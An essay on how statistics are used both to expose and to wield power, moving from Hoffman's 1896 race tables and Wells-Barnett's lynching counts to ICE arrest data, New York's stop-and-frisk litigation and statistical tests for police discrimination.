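# Statistics and machine learning as tools for exposing power and for exercising it

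## The question and the terms it depends on

Statistics are numerical descriptions of groups, such as how many people live in a place, how many of them die in a year and how many the police arrest. Governments and companies collect most of these figures and use them to set taxes, price insurance and decide where to send police officers. Since at least the nineteenth century, trade unions, reformers and campaigners have also used statistics to show that an institution discriminates, lies or neglects the people in its care. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in old records and applies them to new cases, is now used for both purposes. Whether people can use numbers to expose power as much as to support it is an old question, and two works published in the United States about a year apart show why it has no quick answer.

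In August 1896 the American Economic Association published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, more than three hundred pages of tables and commentary by Frederick L. Hoffman, the statistician of the Prudential Insurance Company. Hoffman told readers that his German birth had spared him any personal bias and that his tables would let them reach their own conclusions. He concluded that Black Americans were physically and morally inferior, that heredity explained this better than living conditions did, and that the race would die out if nothing checked its decline. For crime he relied on the 1890 census of prisoners. Black men made up 10.2 per cent of the male population over fifteen and 29.4 per cent of male prisoners. In Chicago, Black residents accounted for 1.3 per cent of the population and 9.8 per cent of arrests.

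This argument is weakest in its step from prisoners to criminals. A census of prisoners covers people whom police caught and courts or jailers held, so it reflects the conduct of officials as well as that of the prisoners. Hoffman granted that Black suspects in capital cases were easier to catch, but decided that this made no material difference.

The year before, the journalist Ida B. Wells-Barnett had published *The Red Record* (1895), a pamphlet of tables with the opposite purpose. It challenged the standard defence of lynching, that white mobs killed Black men to avenge the rape of white women. In May 1892 she had written in her Memphis newspaper that nobody in that part of the country believed this. In response, her property was destroyed and she was threatened with death if she came home. In the pamphlet she relied on white men's figures. The *Chicago Tribune* compiled lists of lynchings,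 with names, places and accusations, and she used only incidents on those lists so that nobody could accuse her of exaggerating.

Wells-Barnett sorted lynchings by the accusation against the victim and counted them. In 1892 mobs lynched 241 people, 160 of them Black, and had accused 46 of the 160 of rape and 11 more of attempted rape. For 1893 she gave 159 Black victims, 39 of them accused of rape and another 13 of attempted, alleged or suspected rape. The other accusations ranged from murder to insulting whites, and some victims were not accused of anything. Her summary was that mobs had charged fewer than a third of their victims with rape, which is true for both years if only rape is counted. Including attempts and suspicions raises the share to roughly 33 to 36 per cent. The printed accusations for 1893 also add up to only 150, although her figures by state total 159. Even with these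 discrepancies, most of the victims were not accused of rape, which undermines the excuse that lynching was a response to it. But the counts could not show whether the rape accusations were true, and Wells-Barnett had to go through individual cases to argue that many of them concealed consensual relationships.

W. E. B. Du Bois reviewed Hoffman's book in 1897, and in the same year the mathematician Kelly Miller used Hoffman's own tables to answer it at length in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. Miller distrusted the 1890 census, which he thought had missed many Black Southerners, but he rested his case on changing the benchmark, the population against which a rate is compared. Hoffman had read slow Black population growth as a sign of decay. Miller took the decade's immigrants out of the white total and found that the white population had grown by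 13.35 per cent and the Black population by 13.51 per cent. The death rate among Black residents of Washington, 32.6 per thousand, was alarming compared with the rate for white Americans but unremarkable compared with Munich's 33.4. In the army, where men of both races lived under much the same conditions, the Black death rate for 1895 was lower than the white rate.

### What the terms cover

Quantification means turning things into numbers by first agreeing on how to define and count them. Nobody can count the members of a class without a rule for who belongs to it. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019), a survey of sociological work on quantification, describes measurement as resting on such negotiated conventions. Yet Hoffman computed percentages to two decimal places for people he conceded were "so hopelessly mixed" that he could hardly define them.

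Unemployment is a less charged case. The International Labour Office defines an unemployed person as someone who has no work, is actively looking for it, and could start immediately. Each condition needs interpretation. In *Statistics and Social Critique*, Alain Desrosières (2014) asks how to classify someone who works one hour a week, or someone who is ill or on an internship. Desrosières, a historian of statistics and a statistician at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, insisted that such disputes do not mean unemployment is imaginary. Someone still has to decide who counts as unemployed, and the total depends on that decision.

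The unemployment rate is also an indicator, a single number that stands for a complex condition and that people follow over time. Mennicken and Espeland point out that such composite figures circulate far from the people who produced them and still seem precise, whether or not they are.

Statactivism is the use of statistics to criticise an authority and gain freedom from it. The French sociologist Emmanuel Didier and the political scientist Isabelle Bruno coined the word and give its history in *O "estatativismo" como uso militante da quantificação* (Didier and Bruno, 2021). A conference in Paris on 15 May 2012 brought together activists and artists who used statistics and researchers who studied them. The book *Statactivisme*, whose subtitle translates as "how to fight with numbers", appeared in 2014, as did a special issue in English of the Italian journal *Partecipazione e conflitto*.

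The timing had to do with a dispute among critics. French public services had been adopting performance targets and rankings, and doctors, teachers, social workers and judges complained that these methods could not measure the judgement their work required. Some writers then extended the complaint to all quantification. Didier and Bruno thought this a mistake, since people who give up numbers leave them to the powerful. They apply "statactivism" broadly to any use of statistics to criticise an authority, in any century, and narrowly to statistical practices that oppose government by target and ranking. The broad sense includes Wells-Barnett, who was not responding to performance indicators.

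In *Statactivism* (2014), the introduction to the special issue, Bruno, Didier and Vitale divide statactivism into disclosure and affirmation. Disclosure is the use of numbers to denounce a state of affairs or contradict the official account of it. Affirmation is the use of numbers to establish that a group or a problem exists, by treating scattered and dissimilar situations as instances of one thing. In ordinary English, though, saying that statistics affirm power means that they support it. It is safest to keep "affirmation" for their sense and to use "support" for the ordinary one.

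Affirmation by technique can coincide with support for the existing order. Hoffman did both when he grouped millions of people of varied ancestry and circumstances into one statistical race with "tendencies" of its own. Wells-Barnett drew the same line between Black and white when she counted lynching victims, so making a group visible in figures does not determine who will benefit.

Counter-data are data that people collect to contest a dominant institution or its account of things. Olojo (2024), in *Counterdata*, traces the idea to counter-mapping, a term Nancy Peluso used in 1995 for forest maps in Kalimantan, Indonesia, that differed from the state's. The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher later based the phrase "counterdata actions" on it. In Olojo's definition, the community's control over what to collect and what to do with it matters as much as correcting the record. Olojo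 counts Wells-Barnett as an early practitioner and says she knew the *Tribune*'s data were incorrect. But in her pamphlet she called the newspaper's record undisputed and built her case on that. Her tables are better described as disclosure from someone else's list. The difference matters in practice because a critic who borrows figures gets their gaps as well as their credibility.

Data activism is a wider term that covers any political action that uses or targets data. Olojo applies it to communities that gather figures about themselves. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, is more concerned with people who defend themselves against data collection, for instance by encrypting their messages. Milan calls this "reactive data activism", a phrase from earlier work with Lonneke van der Velden. Staying out of a database is activism in this sense, though it produces no counter-data.

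Critical data studies examines how people make data, whose interests the data serve and how the data affect the people they describe. Hepp, Jarke and Kramp, in *New Perspectives in Critical Data Studies* (2022), trace the field to the argument over "big data". In 2012 danah boyd and Kate Crawford questioned whether very large data sets were as objective as their promoters supposed. Dalton and Thatcher named the field in 2014, Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault called for more theory and more empirical work the same year, and the first Data Power conference took place in 2015. The two literatures thus developed at almost the same time, although the French group worried that critics would abandon numbers and the data scholars worried that everybody else trusted them too much.

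### The state's instrument and the outsider's

One line of thought starts from the shared root of "statistics" and "state". In seventeenth-century England, William Petty promoted a systematic science of social numbers that he called political arithmetic, which Mennicken and Espeland connect with public finance and the colonisation of Ireland. In lectures in Paris in 1978, the philosopher Michel Foucault argued that European governments had gradually come to treat the population as the thing they governed. A population in this sense has rates of birth, death and disease, which no single household can see but a ruler can try to change. Statistics made these rates visible, so governments could act on them.

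In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that officials cannot tax, conscript or police a society whose local arrangements they do not understand, so they simplify it by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses. He called the result legibility. Much of the book concerns the harm that followed when planners with too much power mistook the simplified picture for the whole. If Foucault and Scott are right, a critic who cites official figures has already accepted much, including the state's way of classifying people.

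In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter calls quantification a "tool of weakness". As Desrosières reports the thesis, established classes seldom need statistics, because their dominance rests on what everyone takes to be natural. People without that advantage use figures to expose an injustice and overcome custom. Desrosières adds that these people often belong to the educated middle class rather than the poorest, and that they have little power but the skill to build a statistical argument.

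*The Red Record* fits this closely. It opens with a letter from Frederick Douglass, the most celebrated Black orator of the century, who praises Wells-Barnett for her facts and says of his own speeches, "my word is feeble in comparison." A Black woman in exile could not expect white readers to believe her over governors and bishops, but they might believe the *Tribune*.

But people can be weak in Porter's sense without being oppressed. Much of his book deals with engineers, accountants and actuaries who adopted strict numerical rules because outsiders distrusted their judgement. An insurer that has to defend charging Black customers more is in a similar position. The entry on *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* in a historical bibliography of medicine lists the need to defend this practice among the motives for Hoffman's work. Porter's thesis is good at predicting that people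 whose word is not enough will turn to numbers, but it does not predict whether they will use them to expose power or to exercise it.

Desrosières stood between the two positions. He held that a statistic that institutions have adopted helps to make reality as well as reflecting it. He denied that this was relativism, since prices do rise and people do lose their jobs. But there are several defensible ways to define and count inflation, and choosing among them has consequences. Around 1990, for example, the French government planned steep increases in cigarette prices as part of a law against smoking. Employers and unions used the price index in wage bargaining, so officials proposed taking tobacco out of it to avoid an inflationary effect. After protests, the statisticians published one index with tobacco and one without, and left managers and unions to work out which to use.

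The same pattern can also support opposite politics. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet helped to establish that crimes and suicides recur at steady rates from year to year. Desrosières notes that a conservative could infer that nothing will change them. Marx reasoned that if social relations do not depend on the goodwill of individuals, the system has to change. This middle position seems the most useful of the three, because it leaves the political effect of a number open until one knows who defined it and who took it up. It also leaves room for both critics who accept official figures and critics who reject how officials calculate them, and it implies that a rival number's success depends partly on who supports it.

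### Three readings of "as much as"

Someone who asks whether numbers expose power as much as they support it may be asking about possibility, frequency or effect.

Whether statistics can expose an institution or a practice is nearly settled, because one sound case is enough to show that they can, and the lynching tables are such a case. In an older example, from 70 BC, Cicero used figures to accuse Gaius Verres of making indecent profits from tax collection, although Mennicken and Espeland remark that his calculations were suspect.

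Frequency is much harder to judge because nobody records all the ways people use statistics. Institutions work with figures every day, so by simple count the supporting uses must far outnumber the critical ones. The critical uses that people remember are also likely to be the successful ones, so famous examples are a poor sample.

The question matters most when it is about effect, and by that measure Hoffman's book appears to have outdone Wells-Barnett's pamphlets, also from the 1890s. The historian Evelynn Hammonds, quoted on the history site Bunk, ranks the book among "the most influential documents in social science" of its time. Statistics can also persuade people without soon ending the practice they document. Olojo credits Wells-Barnett's pamphlets with changing how people talked about lynching, but Congress did not make it a federal crime until 2022.

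Cases as different as a pamphlet and a predictive algorithm can be compared by asking the same three questions about each. What did the number show that people had not known, or had been able to deny? What changed afterwards, whether in law, budgets, official conduct or only debate? Who else used the number, and for what? The last question is easy to forget, but anyone can use a published figure. Hoffman also cited the *Chicago Tribune* on lynching. He noted that the evidence fell short of the official data he preferred, but still wrote that the lynching of Black men was "usually for rape". In the tallies that Wells-Barnett had printed for 1892 and 1893, the most common accusation was murder.

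## Turning an institution's own records against it

Wells-Barnett took her list of lynchings from a newspaper. Critics can also take figures from the institution they are criticising, which then has trouble dismissing numbers its own staff recorded. The work usually has four steps. Critics first obtain the records, which may take a lawsuit. They then find a standard that the institution itself professes, such as equal treatment, so that nobody can accuse them of applying their own. Next, they compare the records with that standard. The last step, and the hardest, is to anticipate the innocent explanation the institution will offer for any gap and test it, if possible on the same records.

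In *Les Héritiers* (1964), the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron did this to French education, which claimed to make up for the accidents of birth. According to Didier and Bruno, the two sociologists cross-tabulated the official occupational category of students' fathers with measures of student life and academic success. The most prestigious courses went to children whose families had plenty of what Bourdieu called cultural capital, roughly the knowledge, speech and habits that teachers reward. By treating this inheritance as merit, schools made the inequality worse. Many readers already half knew this from experience. Didier and Bruno think the statistics mattered because people who had done badly at school could stop blaming themselves. The sociologist Luc Boltanski credited the book with a significant part in the change of mood before the revolt of May 1968.

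Boltanski also saw a limit to this kind of criticism. In *Statactivisme*, a review of the French book of that name, Raoult (2015) reports that Boltanski asked how statistics can uncover what the official picture hides if they can count only what somebody has already categorized, and if the categories are tied to particular interests. He answered by distinguishing reformist from radical criticism. Reformist critics use an institution's own categories to show that it breaks its promises. Radical critics, who are often artists, draw on experiences that no institution has categorized, and they can ask whether the institution should exist at all. *Les Héritiers* was reformist, since Bourdieu and Passeron never questioned whether there should be schools.

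Critics who accept this limit gain some legitimacy in return. In *Des chiffres en lutte*, Pilmis cites Desrosières's remark that a statistical argument owes part of its legitimacy to the institutions that supply the data. But people who argue from official records generally end up asking an institution to behave as it says it does. This is as true of immigration and police records as it was of French schools.

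### Immigration arrests in the United States

The second Trump administration has repeatedly said that its immigration arrests target "the worst of the worst". US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) records any criminal conviction or pending charge for each person it arrests. The Deportation Data Project, based at UC Berkeley and UCLA, obtains these records through Freedom of Information Act requests and lawsuits and posts them for anyone to use. Blair and Hausman (2026), who are part of the project, explain in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* that its staff do not start their own analysis until the data are public. This is a good rule for critics, since it lets opponents check their calculations from the first day.

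FactCheck.org's *As ICE Arrests Increased, a Higher Portion Had No U.S. Criminal Record* (2026) used the project's data on arrests between 20 January and 15 October 2025. Of the people arrested, 36.5 per cent had a criminal conviction, 29.8 per cent had only a pending charge and about a third had neither. *65 Percent of People Taken by ICE Had No Convictions* (Bier 2025), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, had reported a similar share without convictions in June. The trend is harder to reconcile with the administration's claim than the average. The share with convictions fell from 44.7 per cent in the first three months to 31.8 per cent in the three months ending in mid-October, while the share with neither a conviction nor a charge rose from 21.9 to 40.5 per cent.

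Blair and Hausman found that between the last six months of the Biden administration and January 2026, arrests of people without convictions multiplied by 8.7, while arrests of people with convictions for violent crimes rose by 37 per cent. Officials could therefore say truthfully that they were arresting more violent criminals, even though these people made up a shrinking share of the total. In July 2026, more than half of the 49,000 people arrested had no criminal record, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026). The share for the whole period since January 2025 was nearly 40 per cent.

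A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, told the *Post* that the data had "not been reviewed, audited, or given context" and that nearly 70 per cent of the people arrested had convictions or pending charges. The 70 per cent figure includes people with pending charges, who may turn out to be innocent. Counting both groups gives 66 per cent for the period that FactCheck.org studied, though only about 60 per cent for its last three months. The objection that the data had not been reviewed is weak because DHS's own records support its critics. WCBI's *Less than 14% of those arrested by ICE in Trump's 1st year*, a CBS News report, cites a DHS document in which nearly 40 per cent of the people arrested in the first year had no criminal record.

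Officials also argued that many people with clean American records had committed crimes abroad. The released records contain no foreign convictions, so nobody can check this claim against them, and DHS has published no figures to support it. Finally, the spokesperson argued that everyone arrested had committed a crime by entering the country illegally. But many had entered on valid visas and overstayed, which is a civil violation.

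Critics have to choose definitions too. ABC News' *Just 3% of recent ICE detainees had a violent felony conviction* (2026) counted only convictions for homicide, sexual assault, robbery or assault. The DHS document's figure for violent crime is just under 14 per cent, but it includes people accused by police but not convicted. Both figures are far below what "the worst of the worst" implies, and a careful critic would quote both.

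So far the figures have changed the debate more than they have changed the number of arrests. Monthly arrests did fall below 30,000 in February 2026, but the *Post* attributes this to outrage after immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minneapolis. Arrests then rose to record highs in June and July. Kocher (2026) argues in *ICE's Summer Enforcement Surge Driven by People with No Criminal History* that nobody could have described the surge in this detail without the outside release, because ICE will not publish the information. That is a real gain, but an analyst who counts people without convictions has accepted the government's premise that a conviction is what makes a deportation legitimate. This is Boltanski's limit, and it harms immigrants who do have old convictions.

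### New York's stop forms

The fullest example of the method is a lawsuit over police stops in New York. American police officers may briefly detain people on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, a lower standard than an arrest requires, and may frisk those they also suspect of being armed. After each stop, New York officers had to fill in a form, the UF-250, which consisted mostly of checkboxes with labels such as "furtive movements" and "suspicious bulge". David Floyd and three other men sued the city in 2008 on behalf of everyone police had stopped unlawfully. Judge Shira Scheindlin decided the case, *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), after a nine-week trial.

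The two sides agreed on the basic counts. Officers recorded 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and the annual number rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011. They frisked people in 52 per cent of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of the frisks. In 88 per cent of stops the officer neither made an arrest nor issued a summons. Black people accounted for 52 per cent of the stops, Hispanic people for 31 per cent and white people for 10 per cent. In 2010 the city's residents were 23 per cent black, 29 per cent Hispanic and 33 per cent white.

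The plaintiffs judged the stops by the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment requires reasonable suspicion for a stop, and the Fourteenth forbids police to choose people by race. The plaintiffs asked the court to bring stop and frisk within the law, not to end it, so this too was reformist criticism.

Because nobody could examine 4.4 million stops one at a time, Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor and the plaintiffs' expert, wrote rules for sorting the forms. In general, he called a stop "apparently unjustified" if the officer had ticked only one box, either a weak reason on the front or a supporting circumstance on the back. These rules favoured the police. A form with only "furtive movements" and either "high crime area" or "suspicious bulge" passed. About 200,000 stops still failed, around 6 per cent of those that officers had made without a radio call.

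Fagan also checked whether the ticked boxes were informative. Officers ticked "high crime area" on about 55 per cent of forms, regardless of how much crime the area had. One officer ticked the same four boxes on 99 per cent of his forms in a sample quarter. Officers reported furtive movements in 48 per cent of their stops of Black people and 40 per cent of their stops of white people, and Scheindlin saw no evidence that Black people's movements were more furtive.

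Attacking the data, often an effective defence against this kind of evidence, was difficult here because the main faults in the database favoured the city. Officers did not fill in a form for every stop, and the form recorded only their account and let them tick a box instead of giving an explanation. Scheindlin concluded that the true number of unjustified stops was probably far higher than 200,000 and would never be known.

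For the claim about race, Fagan used regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured factors constant. The racial composition of a police precinct or census tract predicted the number of stops there better than its crime rate did. He also found that within areas, police were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even after allowing for crime, patrol strength and social and economic conditions. This held in areas with little crime and in mostly white ones. It also held when he replaced precincts with census tracts and quarters with months, so it is unlikely that he had picked units to suit the result. But regression can account only for measured factors, and he measured crime by complaints in police files, which officers can manipulate.

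### Residents or suspects

The city's main answer concerned the benchmark, which had been disputed before. In 1999, Fagan led a study of 175,000 earlier forms for the state's attorney general. It found that police stopped Black and Hispanic people more than their share of local crime would explain. Police officials objected that the study measured crime by arrests when it should have used victims' descriptions of suspects. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) later made the argument from arrests in a statistics journal, in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy*.

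Also in 2007, the department received a more favourable analysis. Greg Ridgeway of RAND, a research organisation, wrote a report on racial disparities in the department's stops, with funding from the New York City Police Foundation. He used the more than 500,000 forms for 2006 to compare the people stopped with several populations.

| Benchmark | Stops of Black pedestrians | Stops of Hispanic pedestrians |
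|---|---|---|
| Residents in the census | 50% above their share | Equal to their share |
| People arrested | Almost equal to their share | 6% above their share |
| People in suspect descriptions | 20–30% below their share | 5–10% above their share |

The same forms thus suggest that police stop Black people too often or not often enough, depending on the row. Black people made up 53 per cent of stops in 2006 and a little under a quarter of the population, so their share of stops was more than double their share of the city's residents. Even the top row's figure of 50 per cent represents a smaller disparity than that, presumably because it allows for where the stops took place.

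RAND called the census the least reliable benchmark, because residents differ in how often they commit crimes and how often they meet the police. It considered suspect descriptions more promising but said they had "serious pitfalls", and it warned that any conclusion from such comparisons was questionable. Still, police officials hailed the report for finding no pattern of racial profiling, according to The New York Sun's *Study Finds No Pattern of Racial Profiling*.

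RAND's second analysis compared each officer's stops with those of colleagues who worked in the same places at the same times, rather than with an outside population. Among the 2,756 officers who made the most stops, five had stopped substantially more Black people than their colleagues and ten had stopped substantially more Hispanic people. This method can catch an officer who behaves unlike the rest, but if all the officers in a precinct stop too many Black people, none of them will stand out. RAND's conclusion that the department did not need a large-scale restructuring was therefore stronger than this part of the evidence supported.

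In *Rand Report Glosses Over Racial Disparities in NYPD's Stop-and-Frisk Practices*, Donna Lieberman, director of the New York Civil Liberties Union, said that about 90 per cent of the people stopped in 2006 had been doing nothing unlawful. Outsiders also could not easily redo RAND's analysis. The ACLU complained in *Flawed Report Glosses Over Racial Disparities in NYPD's Stop-and-Frisk Practices* (2007) that the department had not adequately shared the data with the public or the City Council, despite months of requests.

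At the trial the city's experts again used suspect descriptions as their benchmark. Black and Hispanic people made up 87 per cent of the people stopped in 2011 and 2012, and about 83 per cent of known suspects. Fagan's benchmark combined the local population with the local crime rate, to account for heavier police patrols where there is more crime. Scheindlin preferred it because nearly nine in ten stops led to no arrest or summons. She reasoned that if most of the people stopped are innocent, they should resemble the area's residents rather than its criminals. Only 13 per cent of stops involved someone who fitted a specific description. The suspect data were also incomplete, and even after the city's experts added arrest records, they knew the offender's race in only about 63 per cent of crimes.

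The city's expert Dennis Smith asked how anyone knew that the people released were innocent, since a stop might have prevented a crime. An assistant police commissioner testified that the proportion of such cases could be anything from zero to half and that nobody knew. Scheindlin dismissed the theory as speculation. She also reasoned that racial profiling would produce the same match between the people stopped and crime suspects that the city offered as proof of fairness. Other evidence showed that commanders told officers to stop "the right people", meaning the groups that appeared most often in local crime complaints, and under such a policy the people stopped will naturally match the suspects.

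This argument seems right for stops on general suspicion, which were the great majority. Suspect descriptions are a reasonable benchmark when officers are looking for a particular person. The resident population is an imperfect benchmark too, because a census counts people where they live and police may stop them elsewhere. Fagan's adjustments dealt with only part of that problem.

### The ruling and what followed

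Scheindlin ruled in August 2013 that the city had violated both amendments. She relied partly on the regressions, but also on evidence that commanders had pressed officers for more stops without asking whether they were lawful, and on testimony about nineteen individual stops. She found the stop or the frisk unconstitutional in fourteen of them. She ordered policy changes, a pilot of body-worn cameras in one precinct of each borough, a process for consulting communities, and an independent monitor. An appeals court suspended the order that autumn and gave the case to another judge, but a new mayor dropped the city's appeal in 2014 and the remedies went ahead.

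Recorded stops fell from 686,000 in 2011 to fewer than 50,000 in 2014. Much of the decline came before the ruling, while the lawsuit and a public campaign were under way, so the ruling cannot account for all of it. The case is still one of the clearest in which an institution's own records helped to change its conduct.

New York police were still making unlawful stops in 2025. In the NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026), police supervisors judged 1 per cent of a set of stops from the first half of the year unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 11 per cent of the same stops unlawful. The figures are worse for specialised units, whose officers start most of their stops themselves. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) reports that the monitor examined a sample of 603 stops and that 91 per cent of the people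 these units stopped in 2025 were Black or Hispanic. According to New York Amsterdam News (2026), the monitor found 83 per cent of the units' stops, 69 per cent of their frisks and 62 per cent of their searches lawful, all below the 85 per cent it had required. Specialised units have also drawn attention in Cincinnati, where *Analysis finds disparities in stops by Cincinnati Police task forces* (Swartsell, July 2026) reported on an analysis by Campaign Zero, a group that campaigns for police reform.

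### What searches find

Because benchmarks are easy to dispute, researchers have looked for tests that don't need them. The outcome test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, uses only the results of searches that police carried out. If officers search members of one group on weaker evidence than members of another, a larger share of those searches should find nothing. A lower success rate for one group therefore suggests that police require less evidence to search its members.

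Scheindlin used this reasoning. Officers seized weapons in 1.0 per cent of their stops of Black people and 1.4 per cent of their stops of white people, and other contraband in 1.8 and 2.3 per cent respectively. After allowing for other factors, Fagan found that the odds of any further enforcement action were 8 per cent lower if the person was Black. RAND's raw figures for 2006 had shown a much larger gap, with frisked white suspects 70 per cent more likely than Black suspects to have a weapon. When RAND compared stops in similar circumstances, the gap shrank to eight weapons per thousand frisks of white suspects against seven per thousand for Black suspects, a difference that could be due to chance.

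The outcome test is simple, but it can make fair officers look biased. For example, police might search anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband, regardless of group. If half the people they search in group A have a 10 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance, 30 per cent of those searches would find contraband on average. If half the people they search in group B have a 10 per cent chance and half have a 20 per cent chance, the figure would be 15 per cent. The test would indicate bias against group B, even though police applied the same threshold to everyone.

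The mistake is to treat an average as a threshold. Bias depends on how suspicious someone must seem before police will search them, but the success rate covers everyone they search, including people far above that threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can also hide bias. Suppose police lower the threshold for group B to 5 per cent, and that half of the people they now search in B have a 5 per cent chance and half have a 55 per cent chance. The success rate in B is then 30 per cent, the same as in A, so the test detects no bias, even though police are searching people in B whom they would not search if they belonged to A.

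Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed a remedy in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017). Their threshold test takes how often police search each group and how often those searches succeed, and infers the threshold that best explains both rates. The test has to assume a general shape for how risk varies within a group, which nobody observes, but this is a weaker assumption than the one behind the outcome test.

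The choice of outcome also matters. Whether someone is carrying a gun doesn't depend on what the officer thinks of them, but an arrest is partly the officer's decision. Fagan found that, among people arrested or given a summons after a stop, Black people were about 30 per cent more likely to be arrested than white people suspected of the same crime. Counting arrests as successes would therefore make stops of Black people look better justified than they were. The same caution applies to recent figures from Los Angeles. LAist's *LAPD keeps stopping Black Angelenos at higher rates* (2026) reports that stops of Black people there often end without a ticket or an arrest. This is consistent with the idea that police need less reason to stop a Black person, but it can't prove it without information about what the officers saw.

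### Daylight and darkness

Greg Ridgeway, who also wrote the RAND report, and Jeffrey Grogger introduced a cleverer comparison for traffic stops in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops From Behind a Veil of Darkness* (2006). Officers can see a driver's race less easily at night, so if they use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than after dark.

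The test uses only evening hours that are light in one season and dark in another. Comparing all of day with all of night would mislead because different people drive at noon and at midnight, whereas many of the same people drive home at half past six in June and in December. Suppose that Black drivers account for 30 per cent of stops at this hour when it is light and 25 per cent when it is dark. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are then 30 to 70 in daylight and 25 to 75 in darkness, and dividing the first by the second gives about 1.29. A ratio above 1 suggests that seeing the driver affects whom the police stop. The test does not require knowing how many Black drivers were on the road, but it assumes that their share at that hour does not change with the light.

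Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of profiling in Oakland, California. Emma Pierson and colleagues reached a different result with far more data in *A Large-scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States* (2020). They compiled nearly 100 million traffic stops and found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark than in daylight. A threshold test also suggested that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers.

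The veil-of-darkness test is probably better at detecting bias than at ruling it out. Street lamps let officers see some drivers at night, which shrinks the difference between daylight and night-time stops. Officers can also go by the model of the car or the neighbourhood, which are visible in the dark and may be associated with race. Drivers who expect to be stopped may keep more carefully to the speed limit when police can see them, which would lower their share of daylight stops and conceal profiling. The test can also overstate bias, for instance if one group drives more in summer. It covers only officers' choices about which passing cars to stop. If commanders send most patrols to Black neighbourhoods both day and night, the ratio stays at 1.

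### People missing from the records

All comparisons of what happens after a stop have a further weakness, because police records leave out the people officers saw but did not stop. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed that this omission can distort the results even for the people in the records.

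In an invented example, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians. In each group, 100 people behave in a seriously suspicious way and 200 do something trivial, such as looking over their shoulder. The officers stop everyone in the serious cases but only the Black pedestrians in the trivial ones. They use force on 20 of the 100 white people stopped. Among the Black people stopped, they use force in 30 of the 100 serious cases and 6 of the 200 trivial ones. The records therefore show force in 20 per cent of the 100 stops of white people and 12 per cent of the 300 stops of Black people.

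The police used more force against Black people for the same behaviour, and they also used it on six people whom they would not have stopped had those people been white. An analyst who has only these records would still conclude that the police are gentler with Black people, because the harmless stops lower the rate of force. Knox and colleagues derived the size of this error and a range of possible corrections. When they reworked published results on the use of force, including some from New York's stop forms, they found that the usual method can severely understate discrimination or miss it altogether.

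This weakens RAND's reassuring finding that racial differences in frisks, searches and force were small once a stop had begun. It also affects Fagan's finding that, among people they had stopped, officers were about 14 per cent more likely to use force on Black people than on white people. If officers also stopped Black people on weaker grounds, his figure is probably too low.

Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues replied that the problem is less general than it looks. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022), they start by defining whose decision is under study and when that person makes it. A prosecutor, for example, decides whether to charge people whom police have already arrested. Even if the arrests were biased, an analyst can ask whether the prosecutor would have treated those same people differently had they seemed to be of another race. The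 analyst can answer this from the records if, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race is unrelated to the strength of the case, a condition they call subset ignorability.

In the invented example, if the form reliably separated serious from trivial behaviour, an analyst could compare the serious cases and correctly find force in 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. So the two papers agree on more of the mathematics than the dispute suggests, and differ mainly on how often real records contain enough detail. A prosecutor's file, with its witness statements and criminal histories, may come close, but a UF-250 with a tick beside "furtive movements" does not, so for police stops the worry that Knox and colleagues raise looks like the stronger one. Even a perfect form would not show how much harm biased stops do in total, because there are no trivial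 stops of white people to compare with the other 200.

Some stops leave no record. RAND expected officers to document most of their stops, since they used the forms to prove that they were working, but warned that the most troubling stops might be missing. The incentive has since changed, because a form now gives a court-appointed monitor something to criticise. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, reports that New York police failed to document almost 10,000 stops in 2025, and NYPD Monitor still described the problem as persistent in October 2026. Scheindlin ordered the first trial of body-worn cameras after complaining that, without recordings, she had to decide between conflicting memories. The monitor's team can look for undocumented stops on video from these cameras, but outsiders who have only the forms cannot detect them.

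## New categories and rival indicators that change priorities

Critics have to create their own category when an institution's forms don't record a problem. If officials do measure the problem but their indicator leaves out what the critics care about, the critics can publish a rival indicator. This is harder than citing an institution's own figures against it, because other people have to start using an unfamiliar number.

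### One group under two names

In 2001 two French writers, Anne and Marine Rambach, gave freelance journalists, researchers without a post and artists who struggle to get paid a shared name, *intellos précaires*, or precarious intellectual workers. These people do not obviously belong together, and each may blame a bad year on a lack of talent. Didier and Bruno, drawing on research by Cyprien Tasset, explain how the Rambachs turned them into a group. The Rambachs focused on what most of them shared, a good education without the stable job it had seemed likely to lead to, and treated their other differences as unimportant. They argued that society had caused this by devaluing intellectual work. Then they urged the precarious to unite and count themselves, and published the figures they had managed to gather.

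A year later the American urban theorist Richard Florida published a book on the "creative class". His group is much larger but includes many of the same people, and he describes their unsettled careers as a search for creative opportunities. A translator with three clients and no sick pay fits both descriptions. Calling her a precarious intellectual gives her a grievance to take to employers and the government, while calling her a member of the creative class makes her an asset that firms and cities should compete for, with seemingly little to complain about.

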